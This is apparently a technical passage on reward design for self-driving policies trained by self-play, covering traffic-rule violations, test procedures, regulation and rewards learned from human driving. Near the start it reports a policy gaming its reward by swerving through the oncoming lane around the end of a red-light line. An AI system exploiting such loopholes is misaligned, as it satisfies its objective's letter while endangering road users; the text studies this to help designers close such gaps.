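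The policy often ran red lights in the CARLA simulator. Its red-light violation rate on the standard test routes was 2.20, compared with 0.01 for Gigaflow. Sisask et al. watched 110 of the violations and found two causes.

About 84% of the red-light violations happened as the light changed. In training, the reward penalized a car if its outline touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA instead counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line. The policy had learned the training definition. The reward also does not penalize crossing on yellow, so it gives the policy no incentive to stop even when the car could do so comfortably.

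In the other 16%, or about 18 cases, the policy exploited a loophole. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The policy pulled into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty.

The published weights suggest why this increased the reward. At the strictest setting, a car loses 1 point for crossing the red line. It loses about 0.25 points per second for driving against the direction of a lane, if the program measures its angle against the oncoming lane. The penalty for a two-second detour is therefore about 0.5 points, roughly what a car could gain from waypoints in the ten seconds it would otherwise spend waiting. Half the drivers in training had a direction weight of at most a tenth of the maximum, so they lost 0.05 points or less for the same detour. The policy may have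 learned the manoeuvre under those weights and kept it under the strict ones, though Sisask et al. did not test this explanation.

One proposal is to add a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. Extending the stop line across the whole road would penalise cars that lawfully leave the junction on the other side of the road. In *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a self-play system from Applied Intuition, the simulator registers a violation when the path the car sweeps out crosses the stop line on red. Waiting at the line incurs no penalty. A designer would still have to check whether a car could drive round the line.

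The reward alone does not explain the gap in violation rates between the two systems. As far as Sisask et al. know, Gigaflow modelled the traffic lights and the penalty in much the same way, and they find its low rate puzzling. Gigaflow trained on CARLA's own maps, which may have helped.

### Why it did not stop at stop signs

The Tartu map marks stop signs and give-way signs with the same kind of line. Give-way signs are far more common in the city, so the researchers treated every line as a give-way line and left out any penalty for crossing one. CARLA does require a stop. They reviewed 117 stop-sign violations:

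- In 62%, no other vehicle was at the junction, or none that the car had to deal with.
- In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Most of these violations follow directly from the reward. Stopping at an empty junction delays reaching the next waypoint and avoids no penalty, so the policy drives on. When another car approaches, stopping avoids a crash, but the car can stop anywhere before the point where their paths cross. The researchers' standard was to give way when necessary, and only the last 14% failed it.

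To teach a car to stop fully at stop signs, designers need a map that distinguishes them from give-way signs and a penalty that depends on whether the car has already stopped. Wu and colleagues use such a penalty in their simulator, where a car must stay below a threshold speed for a randomly drawn time before it may cross the line. Judging whether a car gave way is harder, and Sisask et al. have not found a general algorithm for it.

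Wu and colleagues' policy scored 94.19 out of 100 on a standard set of scenes from nuPlan, slightly ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8, but this result does not show whether the policy learned to stop at stop signs. The score covers collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort, speed limits and staying on the correct part of the road, but not stop signs.

Applied Intuition's later self-play system, described in *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together. Chang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that right-of-way conventions and traffic rules may not emerge if they are missing from the objectives, and the Tartu results support this.

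### Meeting unfamiliar drivers

A self-play policy learns the behavior of its own copies. In CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching. It and the oncoming car both braked, and then neither did anything to resolve the situation.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* measured how much a policy depends on familiar traffic. Its researchers trained a policy with terms for crashes, leaving the road and arrival only. They then ran it through 1,000 busy scenes, each time with a different kind of driver in the other cars. These are the results for one training run:

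| Other drivers | At-fault collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive | 3.6% | 79.3% |
| Rule-based lane followers | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| A model that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Normal | 5.0% | 73.7% |
| A mixture of aggressive, normal and cautious | 5.0% | 73.3% |
| Cautious | 5.1% | 69.6% |
| Recordings of human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% |

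The policy looks nearly perfect when the other cars are driven by copies of it. It had at least seven times as many at-fault collisions in every other kind of traffic. The figure for recorded traffic overstates the danger, because a recorded car follows its original path even if the ego vehicle is in the way, while the person who drove it would probably have braked.

Cautious drivers caused more trouble than aggressive ones because, when they waited, the cars behind them had to wait too or find a way round. In one scene, a cautious driver waited at the entrance to a junction for the whole episode, although the human in the recording had driven straight in. Another cautious driver reversed to make room for an aggressive driver turning across its path.

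The trained driver collided about ten times as often among rule-based cars as among copies of itself, and this gap did not close over 100 billion steps of training. With a fuller reward that included comfort and lane terms, the gap was wider and also persisted. The fault therefore lies mainly in the training traffic, and designers who respond by adjusting penalties may be changing the wrong part of the system.

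Training in varied traffic seems to help. Chang and colleagues compared their mixed training with a version in which only the cars learned, the pedestrians followed scripts and there were no cyclists. Both used the same maps and the same rewards for cars, including a crash penalty that doubles when a car hits a pedestrian. Mixed training raised the score from 54.19 to 67.50 on 80 difficult scenes with hazards such as jaywalkers and roadworks. The gain was smaller on a larger set of 335 scenes, from 66.65 to 70.14.

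Wu and colleagues add crashed vehicles, roadworks and rule-based cars with default, assertive and cautious driving styles to their training scenes. On the same 335 scenes, their policy scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, but its main remaining weakness was progress along the route, where it scored 67.1.

### Hesitation and timeouts

In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness in a reward-conditioned policy already trained for 100 billion steps. They ran it with normal weights among all eight kinds of traffic. In busy scenes, 23.1% of runs ended in a timeout and 3.8% in an at-fault collision, compared with 18.5% and 1.9% in randomly chosen scenes. In many timeouts, the car kept giving way or was stuck opposite another car that was also waiting.

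Episodes last only 9.1 seconds, so a driver who waits ten seconds for a safe gap would time out. Some of these timeouts may therefore be sensible waits.

Wei and colleagues' remedy is to go back and try again:

1. After a failure, the program restores the simulator to an earlier moment, chosen from the policy's own estimates of how well the drive was going.
2. It drives on from there under five sets of weights, from cautious to aggressive.
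3. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that would not otherwise have done so, or does so sooner.
4. If the retry succeeds again with fresh random choices, the policy learns to drive that way under its normal weights.

This fixed 45.9% of the timeouts in busy scenes, while the same amount of ordinary extra training fixed 4.9%. Retrying with the original weights helped little, so the gain came mostly from changing the driving style early enough rather than from retrying.

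Designers might expect more aggressive weights to give the same result. The next table compares the options in busy scenes. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise earns up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping.

| Policy | Weights | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Normal | 58.5 | 3.75% |
| Original | Aggressive | 69.9 | 4.38% |
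| After ordinary extra training | Normal | 58.7 | 2.17% |
| After retries | Normal | 66.6 | 2.57% |
| After retries | Aggressive | 73.6 | 1.92% |

Aggressive weights alone increase both progress and collisions. The retries increase progress and reduce collisions compared with the original policy, although ordinary training with normal weights reduces collisions slightly more. The filter in step 3 checks only for crashes and departures from the road, so a retry in which the car cuts in and forces another vehicle to brake hard would pass, and the policy would learn from it. Wei and colleagues did not measure how the finished policy affected other vehicles.

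### A test procedure

Designers should test with the weights they intend to use on the road. They should also write the violation detectors separately from the reward. A detector that used the same stop lines as the Tartu reward would have recorded the detours through the oncoming lane as lawful.

**Violations by rule and distance.** A single total hides too much, so the test should count violations of each rule per 1,000 km and also per opportunity, such as each red light or stop sign the car meets. Otherwise a route with few stop signs makes any policy look obedient. Small samples need care. If a car stops correctly at 300 signs in a row, its true failure rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). The circumstances of the violations then point to the repair:

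| Pattern | What to change |
|---|---|
| The car breaks the rule mainly when nobody is near | Add the missing penalty, or raise it above what the car gains by not waiting |
| The test counts violations that the reward does not | Correct the reward's detector and look for a loophole |
| The car stops, but in the wrong place | Include the position of the line in the term |
| A higher weight makes no difference | Check whether the policy can observe the sign or light |

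**Time below the margin.** At every step, the test should record headway, time to collision (TTC) and side clearance, and report the share of time each spends below its threshold. It should report the seconds after another driver cuts in separately. If headway is often short while TTC is long, the policy is tailgating at a steady speed and the reward needs a headway term. If the car often stays just under a threshold, the threshold should be higher or the penalty should start more sharply. If the margin falls far below the threshold and stays there, the penalty is probably too flat to reward a partial recovery. If only the side clearance is short, the reward needs a stronger side-clearance term, especially around cyclists.

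Designers can use Wei and colleagues' retries to tell a needless stop from a proper one. The tester restores the moment before the stop and lets the car continue with more assertive weights. If the car gets through lawfully, keeps its margin and makes nobody brake hard, the stop was needless. When such stops are common, the designers can shorten an excessive margin, remove penalties that also apply to lawful waiting, or train on successful retries. Lowering the crash penalty is the wrong response, given what aggressive weights did to the original policy. If most retries fail, the car was right to wait, and the time limit may be too short.

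Designers can test what a reward term contributes by removing it and comparing how the driver behaves. Talamini and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2020, between drivers trained with and without penalties for breaking rules. With reward conditioning, designers can do this quickly by setting the term's weight to zero, provided that zero lies within the range used in training. Otherwise they have to train a second policy, preferably several times, because results vary between runs. If removing a term changes nothing, the term is either redundant or ineffective, and hiding the relevant sign or line from the policy helps to tell which. If behaviour stays the same with the sign hidden, as it almost always did in Tartu, the policy was not using the sign. If removing the term improves something else, such as comfort, the two terms conflict, and designers can adjust their weights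 or priority.

The last test repeats the others with drivers that were absent from training, including cautious, aggressive and human-like ones. If violations and short margins appear with both familiar and unfamiliar drivers, the reward needs revising. If they appear only with unfamiliar drivers, the designers should vary the training traffic before changing the penalties. More collisions with aggressive drivers suggest that the policy relies on others to give way, while more timeouts with cautious drivers suggest that it never had to go first in training.

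## Where lawful and cautious driving departs from what people expect

A policy can pass all of these tests and still surprise the people around it, because human drivers don't follow the rules exactly and don't expect others to. A reward that penalises all speeding and every short gap or incomplete stop will produce driving that is lawful and cautious but unlike the rest of the traffic. Whether this difference causes harm depends on the situation.

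### Following gaps and cut-ins

Taieb-Maimon and Shinar (2001), in *Minimum and Comfortable Driving Headways*, asked 30 drivers to follow another car at speeds between 50 and 100 km/h. The headway they found comfortable averaged about one second, and the shortest they thought safe averaged about two thirds of a second. Both are well below the Highway Code's two seconds.

German learner drivers are taught to stay 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, but above 80 km/h, fines start only when the gap falls below 0.9 seconds.

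At 25 m/s, a policy with a strict two-second headway term leaves a gap of 50 metres. If a five-metre car moves into the middle of that gap, it has 22.5 metres in front and behind. That is a headway of 0.9 seconds, about what its driver would normally choose. The 78-metre gap in the RSS example would leave room for two cars at that spacing. The ego vehicle must then drop back 27.5 metres to recover its 50-metre gap, which delays it by 1.1 seconds. Ten cut-ins on one trip would delay it by 11 seconds, so the common worry that a car with a long gap would keep falling back and never arrive is greatly exaggerated.

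Braking to restore headway after a cut-in may surprise the driver behind. Suppose a designer combined a two-second headway term with the German formalisation's three-second allowance for restoring the gap after a cut-in, and the vehicle that cut in stayed at 25 m/s. To comply in time, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 2.6 m/s² and slow from 90 to about 62 km/h. At a gentler 1 m/s², it would need almost six seconds. Someone following one second behind will not expect hard braking on a clear road, so the allowance should be long enough for the gentler manoeuvre.

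Early crash reports give some support to this concern. *Examining Accident Reports Involving Autonomous Vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) found that 62% of 26 reported crashes were rear-end collisions, mostly with a conventional car running into the automated one. But a car that rarely hits anything will have a high share of crashes in which someone else hits it, even if it is hit no more often per kilometre than any other car. The reports also describe test vehicles from 2014 to 2017, so they are weak evidence of how current systems brake.

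### Speed relative to the limit

Just under half of cars exceeded the limit on British motorways in free-flowing traffic in 2023, according to government traffic counts. The share was similar on 30 mph roads, but only about a tenth on single-carriageway roads with the national limit, where bends often keep people below it. A 2015 federal survey put the share on American freeways at about 70%. A car that never speeds is therefore noticeably slow on an American freeway, though fairly ordinary on a British motorway.

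Other drivers can pass a slower ego vehicle on a road with several lanes. If the cars in the next lane travel at 30 m/s with two-second headways and the ego vehicle is 10 km/h slower, one of them passes about every 22 seconds. Drivers have to queue behind the ego vehicle when the road has only one lane in each direction. A driver who would have driven at 35 mph but follows it at 30 mph for five miles arrives almost a minute and a half later.

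The best-known evidence from urban roads goes against the common belief that a car driving at the speed limit is a danger among faster traffic. *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, 1997) compared cars that had crashed in Adelaide's 60 km/h zones with other cars passing the same places. The risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60, while cars travelling below 60 had no measurable increase in risk. The study covered human drivers on city streets, so the result may not apply to a freeway where nearly everyone is speeding.

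The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for Great Britain, includes a warning from one respondent that people may drive more aggressively around an automated vehicle that seems too cautious. This is plausible, particularly on single-lane roads, but it is only a prediction.

### Stop signs and Tesla's rolling stop

John Trinkaus observed drivers at the same stop sign in a New York suburb for 17 years. In *Stop Sign Compliance: A Final Look* (1997), he reported that the share who stopped completely fell from more than a third in 1979 to almost none by the mid-1990s. One junction cannot represent the whole country, but most Americans would find the result believable.

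The carmaker Tesla once built this habit into its software. In October 2020 it released a "rolling stop" function to drivers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the agency, describes how the function worked. A car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if:

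- the driver had enabled the function
- the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise it stopped completely.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the function through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function after 15 months. This is some evidence of safety, but the first release went to a limited group, human drivers were supervising, and the filing does not include a count of rolling stops.

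At the low speed of 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s), a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about two metres. The danger is that the car may miss someone, since the function depended on detecting every nearby pedestrian and cyclist. A full stop gives the sensors and the people outside a little more time.

A strict stop-sign term also delays the driver behind by a few seconds at most, even with the three-second wait in the German formalisation. Compared with rolling through at 2.5 m/s, braking to a stop and accelerating again, both at 2 m/s², adds 1.25 seconds plus the time the car stands still.

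Some people resent a robotaxi that stops fully on an empty street. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident interviewed in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), doesn't want to sit behind one. She makes rolling stops herself when she thinks it is safe, but doesn't entirely trust the car to judge the risk.

The problem is also less common in some countries. British junctions mostly have give-way lines, which require a full stop only when other traffic makes it necessary, and Britain does not use all-way stops. A stop-sign term written for California would therefore rarely apply there, while a reward written for give-way lines, like the one in Tartu, would teach a car to roll through most Californian stop signs.

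### Merging and negotiating right of way

The law mostly lets drivers judge when to turn onto a busy road. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference on traffic flow, bases its calculations on the gaps that drivers accept. For a two-lane main road, its basic values are 4.1 seconds for turning left off the road, 6.2 for turning right onto it and 7.1 for turning left onto it.

A policy that insists on somewhat longer gaps can wait far longer than a human driver. If vehicles arrive at random at a rate of q per second and the driver needs a gap of τ seconds, the average wait is

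W = (e^(qτ) − qτ − 1) / q

The table compares a driver who accepts 7.1 seconds with a policy that requires 10.

| Traffic on the main road | Average wait for a 7.1 s gap | Average wait for a 10 s gap |
|---|---|---|
| 600 vehicles an hour | 6 s | 16 s |
| 1,200 vehicles an hour | 22 s | 71 s |

In the heavier traffic, adding less than three seconds of margin more than triples the wait. The figures are approximate because real traffic arrives in clusters, but the wait still grows much faster than the margin. Everyone queuing behind the car waits as well. At the stop sign, by contrast, obeying the rule adds a few seconds however busy the road is.

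Human drivers also negotiate by edging forward, waving each other through or making room for someone trying to merge. A policy that waits for a completely clear gap misses these offers. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular Waymo passenger, told Bindley she once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. A couple of dozen automated cars were being tested in London with safety drivers in October 2026. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) describes passing one that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic of the technology, and this is a single anecdote.

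Some blockages are much more serious. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) recounts a California driver's claim that two Waymos boxed her in for nearly 50 minutes, and reports that as many as five Waymos obstructed police and emergency crews responding to a shooting in Austin. These accounts don't establish that caution was the cause. A car may also block a road because of a technical fault or because it misunderstood the scene, and a more assertive policy would not necessarily help with either.

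Urban drivers in workshops described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) wanted automated cars to be considerate, for example by letting people out at junctions, but not so polite that they confused others. They also thought a driver could be too careful. The workshops involved 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk and were not a representative survey, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

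### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo's cars used to have a reputation for waiting, but by June 2025 they had begun to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). Most human drivers do the same, although it is technically against the rules.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. His example was a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line. Crossing the line is normally forbidden, but so is obstructing traffic, and Waymo's cars now go round the truck as a human driver would.

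Other behaviour is harder to defend as a choice between conflicting rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. Bindley also describes a car that set off alongside another car at a four-way stop instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes moments later without signalling. One resident had heard of a rolling stop, although Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents.

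Jeffries now takes Waymos downtown, which she used to avoid, though the gaps they leave are sometimes small enough to alarm her. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was taken aback when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had walked past the front of it, and he preferred the way the cars drove before. Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, called the change in driving style bizarre and argued that it undermined Waymo's case for safety.

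Waymo told Bindley that its cars had covered 100 million driverless miles and had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. The British consultation cites an earlier Waymo study, which found 85% fewer such crashes over 56.7 million miles. Neither figure shows whether the assertive driving style is as safe as the polite one, because the earlier study ends in January 2025, before the reported change in style, and the later total combines miles driven in both styles. Crash figures also leave out frightened pedestrians such as Schreiber.

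Ludwick did not say how Waymo's engineers made the change, so the example is evidence of how people respond to a driving style, not of what any particular reward term does.

### Violations that few people would excuse

Some violations by automated cars do not result from matching how other people drive. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the reports, the car entered a junction on red or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic.

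Some of the cars stopped completely at the red light and then drove on. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and some drivers complained that the car had misread the signal. This looks more like faulty perception than a system tuned to avoid waiting, though NHTSA had not settled the cause when it opened the case. In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA said it would assess whether FSD can detect signals, signs and lane markings and respond to them properly. It later gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to supply part of its answer (NHTSA, 2026).

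MotorBiscuit, a motoring website, reported that NHTSA was investigating claims that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses, and that schools in Austin had reported 19 violations. Passing a school bus with its stop sign out is not accepted practice anywhere in the United States, so a company could not justify it by pointing to how people drive.

The most serious restriction began on 11 November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and the DMV said that such incursions kept recurring. Another car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and video of that incident also showed it tailgating (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries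 to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*).

Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. It also suspended freeway driving elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had previously used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. On 17 November, Waymo said it was working with officials to resume.

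### Who answers for a violation

When a Tesla breaks a traffic law with FSD engaged, the human driver remains fully responsible, so NHTSA's investigation focuses on whether the system acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to intervene.

Police used to have nobody to cite when a car had no driver. The officers who stopped the Waymo in San Bruno could only speak to a company employee through the car's speaker. Since 1 July 2026, new California rules have allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

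The California DMV can limit a company's fleet size and the locations, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local officials can close an emergency area to automated vehicles, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Companies must report crashes, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Reports of the last two are useful here because hard braking affects the driver behind and an immobilised car can block traffic.

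Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government regards this as a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft principles, which include following traffic law and the Highway Code, behaving predictably and adapting to the conditions. The draft does not rank them, so it leaves open what a car should do when the lawful action is one that other road users don't expect.

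Developers can use ordinary drivers as a model only to a limited extent, because data or comparisons based on human driving should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and follow traffic rules. A company that trained its system to choose speeds using data from all motorway traffic would have trouble meeting that requirement, because many drivers speed.

The principles were still a draft in September 2026, when the industry body ITS UK supported them in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The draft UN regulation uses a similar standard of a "competent and careful" driver. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific version for automated lane-keeping, which would compare the system with a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

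Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, proposed that the person in the driving seat should not be held responsible for how an automated car drives. The Independent reported that sanctions would instead apply to the company that put the vehicle forward for authorisation.

### Obey, adapt or change the rules

One view is that automated vehicles should obey the law exactly. The charity Cycling UK (2019) wants automation to ensure that drivers systematically follow existing rules, which would reduce the danger to cyclists and pedestrians. The draft British principles start from the same position. Participants in the workshops agreed that a driver who breaks rules on the way is not careful and competent, even if they arrive without incident.

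This argument is stronger for companies than for individual drivers, because a company that lets its cars roll through stop signs makes that decision for tens of thousands of cars. Pedestrians can see whether a car has stopped, but not whether it has checked for them properly. And if companies may decide which laws matter, the public loses control over a choice that affects its safety.

One option is for automated cars to follow accepted practice where it is safe. Waymo takes this position on crossing the line to pass a parked delivery truck, and Tesla's rolling stop rested on a similar idea. Other road users predict a car's movements from what drivers normally do, so an unusual action can confuse them even when it is lawful. The purpose of a traffic rule also may not apply in every situation. The line is there to keep cars away from oncoming traffic, so staying behind it protects nobody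 when the road is clear and the only alternative to crossing is to block the street behind the truck.

It is hard to decide what is accepted, and by whom. Drivers may accept that a car starts moving before a pedestrian reaches the kerb, but the pedestrian bears the risk. Common habits can also be dangerous, as the Adelaide study found for speeding.

**Automated vehicles could keep to the law while the rules or the road are changed.** The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission proposed a forum to adapt road rules for automated vehicles. Cycling UK also wants the Highway Code to place more responsibility on those who create the most danger. If a rule is wrong, changing it lets everyone know what to expect, and the designer can write one penalty instead of guessing which violations people will tolerate. Some American states have already changed their rules to let cyclists roll through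 stop signs. Green Car Reports said in *Tesla vehicles recalled for rolling past stop signs* that it knew of no state that allowed cars to do so.

Public consultation can show where people want exceptions to traffic rules. In 2018 the Law Commissions asked whether automated cars should ever exceed the speed limit within tolerances, mount the pavement or edge through pedestrians (Local Transport Today, *Law review for automated vehicles*, 2018). Among respondents, 56% would allow a car onto the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass and 52% to avoid an accident (IAM RoadSmart, *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty*, 2019). Most opposed edging through pedestrians. The respondents chose to take part, so small majorities do not establish what the public thinks. Changing the rules is also slow, so it does not help a car stuck behind a truck today.

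Applied to the four situations, the views lead to quite different driving:

| Situation | Obey exactly | Match practice | Change the rule or road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following and cut-ins | Keeps the advised two seconds and loses about a second per cut-in | Follows at about one second, with less time to react | Enforces longer gaps for everyone |
| Speed | Stays within the limit, which may cause queues on single-lane roads | Speeds with the traffic, at higher risk of injury | Raises limits that are too low, or redesigns roads to slow everyone |
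| Stop signs | Stops fully every time and loses a few seconds | Rolls through when it detects nobody | Replaces stop signs with give-way signs where visibility is good |
| Merging and right of way | Gives way as required, but the law rarely specifies the gap | Accepts the gaps that competent drivers accept | Adds signals or longer merging lanes |

The case for obedience is strongest for speed limits and stop signs. The delay is usually small, speeding increases the risk of injury, and a rolling stop saves about a second but relies on perfect detection. If a stop sign serves no purpose, the road authority can replace it, which also benefits human drivers.

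Following distance is a less clear case because the Highway Code advises a two-second gap, but a shorter one is not automatically illegal. Still, cars cutting into the gap cause so little delay that a designer has no good reason to copy human drivers who follow at one second. It makes more sense to keep the two-second gap and restore it gently after a cut-in.

Matching how people drive helps most when merging, and it seldom requires breaking the law. A car that accepts a seven-second gap instead of waiting for a ten-second one is just as lawful, and it may save the drivers behind it most of a minute. The same is true of a car that takes its turn promptly at a four-way stop. Much of what people dislike about timid automated cars comes from margins their designers chose, so designers can often make a car more assertive without letting it break any rules.

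Cars do need an exception to get past a blocked lane, and lawmakers can write one into the rule, as German law does for solid lines. They don't need one to roll forward before a pedestrian has finished crossing. Doing so saves the passenger a moment, and drivers may be used to it, but nobody has asked pedestrians whether they accept it.

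## Using human driving and human judgement in the reward

Where the law sets no number for a safety margin, designers can derive one from human data, either by recording how people drive or by asking them to judge a drive.

### Rewarding the headways that people keep

The simplest method gives the most reward for the headways that drivers most often keep. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, took 1,341 episodes of one vehicle following another from recordings of a Californian motorway and fitted a lognormal curve to the headways. The reward is the height of this curve at the current headway h:

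F(h) = 1 / (hσ√(2π)) × exp( −(ln h − μ)² / 2σ² ), with μ = 0.4226 and σ = 0.4365

The curve rises steeply, peaks at about 1.3 seconds and then falls slowly. The table compares it with an invented one-sided penalty, which is zero at 2 seconds or more and grows in proportion to the shortfall below 2 seconds.

| Headway | Fitted reward | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | +0.07 | −0.75 |
| 1.3 s | +0.66 | −0.35 |
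| 3 s | +0.09 | 0 |

The one-sided penalty gives the policy no reason to close a long gap. The fitted reward does, because closing the gap from 3 seconds to 1.3 seconds gains 0.57 points per step. But a gap of half a second scores almost the same as one of 3 seconds because both are unusual, and only the shorter one is dangerous. The 2-second gap in the Highway Code earns 0.38, less than a 1.3-second gap, so the policy also gains by following more closely than the Code advises.

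Zhu and colleagues add a penalty when the TTC is below 7 seconds and another for jerk. When both cars hold the same steady speed, those two terms are zero and the headway term alone determines the gap. In simulation, their policy kept headways of 1 to 2 seconds. Its minimum TTC fell below 5 seconds in 8% of episodes, compared with 35% for the recorded drivers, so it closed in on the car ahead less abruptly than they did.

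The recordings cover 45 minutes of one afternoon rush hour in April 2005. According to the fitted curve, 73% of the headways were below 2 seconds and 17% were below 1 second, the level at which Swedish police start issuing fines. Zhu and colleagues also include the length of the vehicle in front in the headway. At 25 m/s, their 1.3-second headway leaves a gap of 27.5 metres behind a five-metre car, or 1.1 seconds from bumper to bumper.

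The fitted curve depends on which recordings are used. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a mean headway of 1.42 seconds on highways, while the Californian curve has a mean of 1.68 seconds. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) shows that the shape of the distribution also changes with speed, so a curve fitted in a traffic jam may be wrong for an open road. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* avoids part of this problem by rewarding a distance that grows with speed and includes the gap people leave when stopped.

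Designers still use the 2005 values. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* applies them to a simulated city street, with a weight of 3 when the passenger asks for fast driving and 1.5 when the passenger asks for comfort. The lower weight makes the reward term weaker, but the term still peaks at the same short gap.

### Inferring the weights from what drivers do

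Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. A common version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, has three steps:

1. At each moment of a recorded drive, a program generates a set of paths the driver could have taken and measures features of each, such as its delay or its closeness to other people.
2. It finds the path nearest to the one the driver took.
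3. It adjusts the weights of the features until the paths that drivers took are as probable as possible.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses this formula for the probability of path i:

P(i) = exp(−w·f_i) / Σ_j exp(−w·f_j)

Here f_i is the list of features of path i, and w is the list of weights. A path with a high weighted total is heavily penalized and therefore improbable.

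Suppose drivers can follow at a gap of 1 second or 2 seconds, and 80% choose 1 second. If the short gap has penalty w_gap and the long one has penalty w_delay, the formula fits when w_delay − w_gap = ln 4, or about 1.39. Penalties of 0 and 1.39 fit the data as well as penalties of 5 and 6.39, but the two pairs would produce different driving. In a queue where hanging back causes no delay, the first pair gives the car no reason to keep its distance, while the second gives it a strong one.

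The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. The side-by-side study adds a small penalty for large weights and forbids negative ones. In the example, this would give costs close to 0 and 1.39. The program would then have inferred that a short gap has almost no cost, because most of the drivers followed closely.

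According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), Abbeel and Ng used inverse reinforcement learning in 2004 to learn several driving styles on a simulated highway. More recent work infers how much a driver cares about others. *SocialTraj* (2025) does this to predict where nearby vehicles will go.

### Penalising departures from a model of human driving

A few weights can't capture everything people do on the road, so *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference model of human driving learned from recorded traffic. It trains simulated drivers by self-play and penalises them for straying from that model.

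At each step, the reference model gives a probability to each of 200 short movements. SPACeR can use these probabilities in two ways. One adds the logarithm of the chosen movement's probability to the reward. The other subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the training objective:

KL = Σ p_policy(a) × log( p_policy(a) / p_ref(a) )

The KL divergence is zero when the policy chooses every movement exactly as often as the reference model does. Suppose that 70% of drivers go ahead in some situation and 30% wait:

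| Policy | Average log-probability reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes ahead | −0.36 | 0.36 |
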